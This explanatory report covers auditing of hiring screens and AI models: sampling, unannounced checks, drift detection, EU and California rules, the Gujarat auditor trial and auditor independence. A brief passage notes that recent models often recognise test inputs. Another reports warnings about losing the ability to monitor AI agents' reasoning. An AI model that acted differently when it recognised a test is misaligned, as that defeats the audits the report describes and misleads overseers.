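A check can also miss a discrepancy because it covers too few cases. Suppose a vendor reports that its screen passes 50% of applicants for driving jobs, and the auditor finds 45% in a random sample. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so the true rate is probably between 42% and 48%, and the vendor's figure looks wrong. With 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points, so the vendor's figure could still be right.

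The auditor and the company should agree on a minimum sample size before the check begins, and treat results from a smaller sample as inconclusive rather than as a pass. Comparing two samples takes more cases than comparing one sample with a fixed figure. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would be barely detectable.

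The timing of checks matters too, as Volkswagen's emissions tests showed. Suppose a chemical plant leaves its emergency shutdown bypassed on one day in ten. If managers know the date of an inspection weeks ahead, they will probably have the shutdown working that day. Unannounced visits on 20 random days would have an 88% chance of finding the bypass at least once.

The company can agree in advance to what the auditor may examine without knowing when the checks will happen. Inspectors can book a driverless taxi as ordinary passengers do. For a hiring screen, the auditor can draw recent cases from the live log at a random time. An unannounced plant visit still needs a safety escort, but the escort can learn of the visit that day.

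### Has the supplier changed the model?

An employer that uses a supplier's language model to screen job applicants also has to check whether the model has changed. Facchini's repeated audit showed that checking the version label is not enough.

A more reliable method is to send the model the same set of test applications at regular intervals. The employer might choose 400, many of them close to the cut-off, where a small change in the model is most likely to change the decision. The employer first runs the set on several different days to learn how much the answers normally vary.

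Suppose two runs usually differ in about eight of the 400 decisions, and one week's run differs from the original in 21. If the differences arise independently, chance alone would produce 21 or more in fewer than one comparison in 10,000. An employer that compares runs every week could set an alarm at 21 differences and almost never get a false alarm.

The employer should record raw scores as well as decisions, because every score can shift slightly without changing many decisions. The test applications should look like real ones and be mixed in with them, since recent models often recognise tests. If the employer replaces only a few test applications each month, it can still compare the results with earlier runs.

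This method shows that the model's answers have changed, but not why. The employer can ask the supplier, but the auditor should repeat the affected tests whatever the supplier says.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems, which include hiring screens. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risk. They must actively collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The product's technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

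Some of the data should come from the logging that another part of the Act requires. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications.

The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt detailed rules, including a template for the plan, by 2 February 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* shows the old text beside the amended text, which instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the requirements for hiring systems start to apply, so vendors that wait for the template may not have enough time to build logging into their products.

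Under Article 72, the provider monitors its own product, so this isn't continuous auditing by outsiders. The article sets no sample size or alarm limit. It says that deployers, such as employers, "may" supply data, so a provider might never learn how the people its screening tool selected performed on the job. But an auditor can compare the provider's records with its monitoring plan. If the provider promised to review 100 decisions a week and its records show 30, the auditor has a clear finding.

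### Objections to continuous auditing

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. If software checks 40 measures every working day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 100 false alarms a year, and staff may well dismiss the two or three real ones. A company can drop measures that nobody would act on, and record the cause of each alarm to help it adjust the limits, although higher limits delay the detection of real faults. The first months will still be difficult because most organisations probably lack the data and experience to set good limits, as Vasarhelyi acknowledged.

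A second problem is that software calculates only the measures someone chose. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. A hiring screen could begin to reject people who took a career break while its impact ratio for women stayed steady, and no alarm would sound. Relying purely on exception reports, as Vasarhelyi expected auditors could eventually do, seems unwise for a system whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. Reviewers should also read random cases without a particular measure in mind, and look into complaints.

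The monitoring software may itself be faulty, and an auditor can easily mistake a lack of alarms for a lack of problems. One workshop participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. An auditor can test a tool by copying old records, changing enough decisions to raise the error rate from 2% to 4%, and seeing how soon the alarm goes off. Cutting off the data for an hour should set off the lowest-level alarm. These tests won't reveal whether a tool calculates the wrong measure, so the auditor should occasionally recalculate the figures from the original records.

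The objection about independence is harder to answer. An auditor who chose the alarm limits and advised on repairs has a reason to conclude that both worked. Vasarhelyi accepted that continuous auditing can be seen as a form of control, and planned for auditors to place their own software inside the systems they audited. If such a system fails, the auditor may share the blame.

Foalem and colleagues describe a useful division in which management does the continuous monitoring and auditors do the continuous auditing. The company's staff would run the daily checks and decide on repairs. The auditor would test those checks, examine serious alarms and report the results. A different auditor would carry out the next full audit. Hiring a second auditor costs more, because they have to learn the system, and it doesn't make either auditor independent of a company that pays them both.

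## Who chooses and pays auditors, and what follows a finding

A company that pays its auditors can usually replace them, so an auditor about to write a harsh report knows that next year's contract may go to a milder competitor.

Letting vendors choose their auditors can bias the published findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a hiring screen is a borderline case, and each auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. A vendor that privately consults three auditors and publishes only the best result has a 66% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.7³). Lenient auditors will also win more clients than strict ones, even if both are sincere.

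Bond ratings show the same problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, as an analyst recalls in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

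An auditor can depend on a company in other ways. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares, and that others may hope to work there later. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a company for access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

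### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

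Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009. From 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
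4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so they could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems:

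| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Ordinary auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points, and the new system cut this to about 5 points. The dust readings suggest that auditors did this mostly by reporting figures between 75% and 100% of the limit, which would look acceptable without attracting attention. Some of this continued under the new system.

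Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement, and these firms evidently knew how to measure pollution properly.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

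The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It had imposed such penalties in the year before the trial, when it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The new system did not noticeably change participation, and about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

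### From factories to software

A city could copy this design for hiring screens. The city would draw an auditor at random from an approved list, pay the auditor from a levy on employers, and have someone else recalculate a random fifth of the impact ratios from the original applications. An auditor who invented the results of ten audits would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of being back-checked at least once. The method might work better than it did in Gujarat, because last year's applications stay the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

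Paying auditors more for agreeing with a second reader would work less well for audits that depend on judgment. Two competent people can read the same safety case for a driverless taxi and disagree, so auditors paid this way might learn to give the expected answer instead of their own. Faults planted by someone else would be a better test of accuracy.

A shortage of auditors would also make random assignment difficult. Gujarat's trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and those tend to specialise. Random assignment could send a biology team to examine a model's hacking ability, so auditors would have to be drawn from teams qualified in the subject. If there were only two or three such teams, a company could still guess which one would be assigned.

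Bias in AI audits may also take a different form. Gujarat's auditors misreported numbers, which a second measurement can expose. An evaluator of AI systems who is under pressure may be more likely to accept a narrow scope or soften the wording of a report, and repeating the tests would not reveal either. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial on AI audits. The Gujarat trial is still strong evidence that incentives can corrupt an audit system whose written safeguards look sound.

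### Four payment models

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Simple, and the auditor can get access by contract | The auditor may lose the client after a bad report |
| A common fund | No single company rewards or punishes the auditor | Large contributors may influence the fund or leave it |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it overlooks a fault that leads to a claim | It has little reason to look for harm that nobody claims for |
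| A public body | It can have legal power to demand records and impose penalties | It may lack staff, expertise or political support |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund for audits of general-purpose AI. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on AI. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period, to keep them from becoming too dependent on one. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund. That would be quick, but it would give the companies a say in the fund's early rules. If contributions remained voluntary, a company could also stop paying after a bad report.

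Insurance worked well for boilers because a boiler explosion is obvious and expensive. A driverless taxi's insurer has a similar reason to inspect the taxi's brakes. But wrongly rejected job applicants rarely sue, so a hiring vendor's insurer has little reason to look for wrongful rejections. Koivula and Tlaie note that insurers would struggle with AI risks that are global and affect many clients at once.

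An employer could pay for an audit while a regulator chooses the auditor and sets the fee. This would remove much of the conflict of interest without requiring a new fund, and it may be the most practical reform for ordinary hiring audits, where each fee is small.

### AI auditors in late 2026

Evaluators of the most capable models have grown quickly but remain small compared with the companies they examine. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

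Anthropic is paying directly for the Accenture evaluators who work inside the company. It has acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and it favours pooled or government money in the long term. It is also discussing a pilot in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds. A nonprofit funded by donations doesn't need a fee from the company it audits, but its donors can change their priorities, and it still needs the company's permission to enter.

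More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The signers also suggested giving several groups of evaluators the same access as the company's own safety staff. A company would find it harder to suppress or discredit a finding that two groups had reached separately.

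California passed the first US laws on who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to a summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 requires anyone in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering or conducting a "covered" audit on or after 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary audit may fall outside the rules.

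Registered auditors must not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and must not review their own earlier work. They also must not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the audited company. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

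SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation". Auditors who want this status must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks, then report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. An executive order of 18 September brought the timetable forward, and the agency must publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. The Mondaq summary gives two deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

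Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, and the independence rules in the summary do not stop a company from choosing and paying its auditor. SB 813 gives companies a reason to commission one, because having had an audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from a model. Unless courts also ask how thorough the audit was, a lenient one could be just as useful to the company as a strict one.

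ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It supplements the general rules for certifying bodies and covers matters such as auditors' competence in AI. The general rules forbid a body to certify a management system it designed. They treat a client's fees as a potential threat to impartiality, but allow them. A certificate, like TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo, covers a company's procedures, not how well each product performs.

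### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. In posts quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation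 of leaking intellectual property and denied sharing any. Wang said the company had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to revoke her access.

OpenAI gave a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the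 company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could mishandle confidential information while honestly trying to help an auditor. What the remaining staff believe happened may affect future audits as much as what actually happened. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

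A written agreement made before the audit could prevent some of these disputes. It would state which employees may talk to the auditors and what they may share, and set up a private channel for anything in doubt. The company would have to tell the auditors if it dismissed or reassigned one of those employees, and the auditors could then interview that person. Koivula and Tlaie want a similar protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

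### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use a covered automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

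New York City's Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under city guidance, employers need not act on the audit results. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.50, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might break other discrimination laws. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

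For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders don't know how many used a covered tool. If 20 employers used one, 90% of them posted an audit, but if 200 did, the rate was only 9%. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

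The uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Under city rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that earlier versions covered most such tools, but that the scope changed late in the drafting.

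Suppose an employer gives the program's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's rating 40%, and years of experience 20%. The program does not outweigh every other criterion, so the employer can decide that it needs no audit. But if the recruiter gives nearly everyone seven out of ten and the applicants have similar experience, the program's score will determine who gets an interview. Another employer could give the same program a weight of 50% and have to audit it. An auditor would need to measure how much each criterion changes the ranking, but the employer brings in an auditor only after deciding that the law applies.

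Employers also have reasons to decide that the law doesn't cover their hiring software. A poor audit result could help applicants sue, and damages could far exceed the law's penalties, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have kept those results private or stopped using the tools in ways the law covers. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

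Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's first two years of enforcement, July 2023 to June 2025, and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

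The department had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that an employer used a program, or whether the law covers it, have little basis for filing one. The Comptroller recommended broader checks that do not wait for complaints, and more help from the city's technology office, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

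Stronger enforcement now looks more likely. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert of 17 November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York State also amended its human rights law in December 2025 to expressly allow claims over discriminatory effects without proof of intent. Posting a bad ratio is therefore riskier, even for an employer that acts on it, which gives employers more reason to avoid an audit.

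Adding inspectors can't fully solve a problem caused by the definition. The city could require employers to register every program that scores or ranks applicants, including those they consider exempt, and to give the reason for each exemption. Inspectors could then check a sample of the exemptions. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audit.

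### Whether findings change systems

Audits can lead companies to improve their products even without legal force. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the same three companies again in August 2018, and added two that the first audit had not covered:

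| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, suggest that it made a difference and that the improvement was not industry-wide. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for those two companies, and companies were not assigned to the audit at random. The researchers also reused the first audit's photographs, so the companies might have improved more on that type of picture than on faces in general.

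Larger changes came later. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition product, and IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. The audits probably contributed, but so did protests against police violence and proposals for regulation, and no one can separate their effects.

A legal settlement can lead to numerical targets with dates, an outside reviewer and court supervision, as one with Meta did. In June 2022 the company settled a US Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its software discriminated in selecting which users saw housing adverts. Meta agreed to make the mix of users who saw each advert, by sex and estimated race, more similar to the mix of users eligible to see it.

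*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Imana and colleagues, found that Meta's new system narrowed the gaps but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Deadlines and an outside reviewer had made Meta act, but the settlement counted how often adverts appeared, not how many different people saw them. Meta could therefore meet the target while fewer people learned about the housing.

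### Publication, repair and suspension

Publication lets outsiders check a finding, compare products and notice if the same fault returns. It was effective against the face-analysis companies partly because customers and journalists could understand the result. But if companies can choose which audits to publish, readers see mainly the favorable ones. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to register each audit before it starts and publish its conclusion, whatever it is. New York City has no central collection of audits, so even the published ones are hard to find.

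A deadline for fixing a known fault limits how long people remain exposed to it. If a hiring screen handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it makes about 82 such errors in 30 days and 500 in six months. The deadline should depend on the harm, and some faults need a temporary measure at once, such as having recruiters read the affected applications. The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms one month to say how they will carry out their auditors' recommendations or to justify not doing so, though the changes themselves may still be delayed.

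Re-testing shows whether the repair worked. It needs new cases, since developers can tune a program to the ones in the report. It also needs a regression set to catch any harm the repair caused elsewhere. If the company tests its own repair, the auditor can repeat a random part of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

The power to suspend a product matters most when a company would rather accept bad publicity than pay for a repair. California could take Cruise's driverless taxis off the road, while New York's hiring law allows only fines. But a regulator that can only issue a warning or order a shutdown may hesitate to order the shutdown, so it also needs intermediate penalties, such as limiting a taxi to certain streets or stopping a hiring screen for one type of job. In Gujarat, the harshest penalties fell on plants far above the limit, and plants only slightly above it had little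 reason to change.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing that companies do for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right, since companies will probably produce only a document if that is all the law requires.

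When a company chooses the auditor and the criteria, can withhold a bad report, and has no duty to fix what the auditor finds, the audit mainly lends the company credibility. A buyer can check the auditor's record. Suppose an auditor has examined 20 hiring screens and passed them all. If one in five such screens had a serious fault and the auditor caught every fault, the chance of 20 passes would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The clients' screens may have been unusually good, or the clients may have repaired the faults before the final report. Otherwise the auditor is probably missing faults or leaving them out, and a buyer should ask to see a report that had bad consequences for a client.
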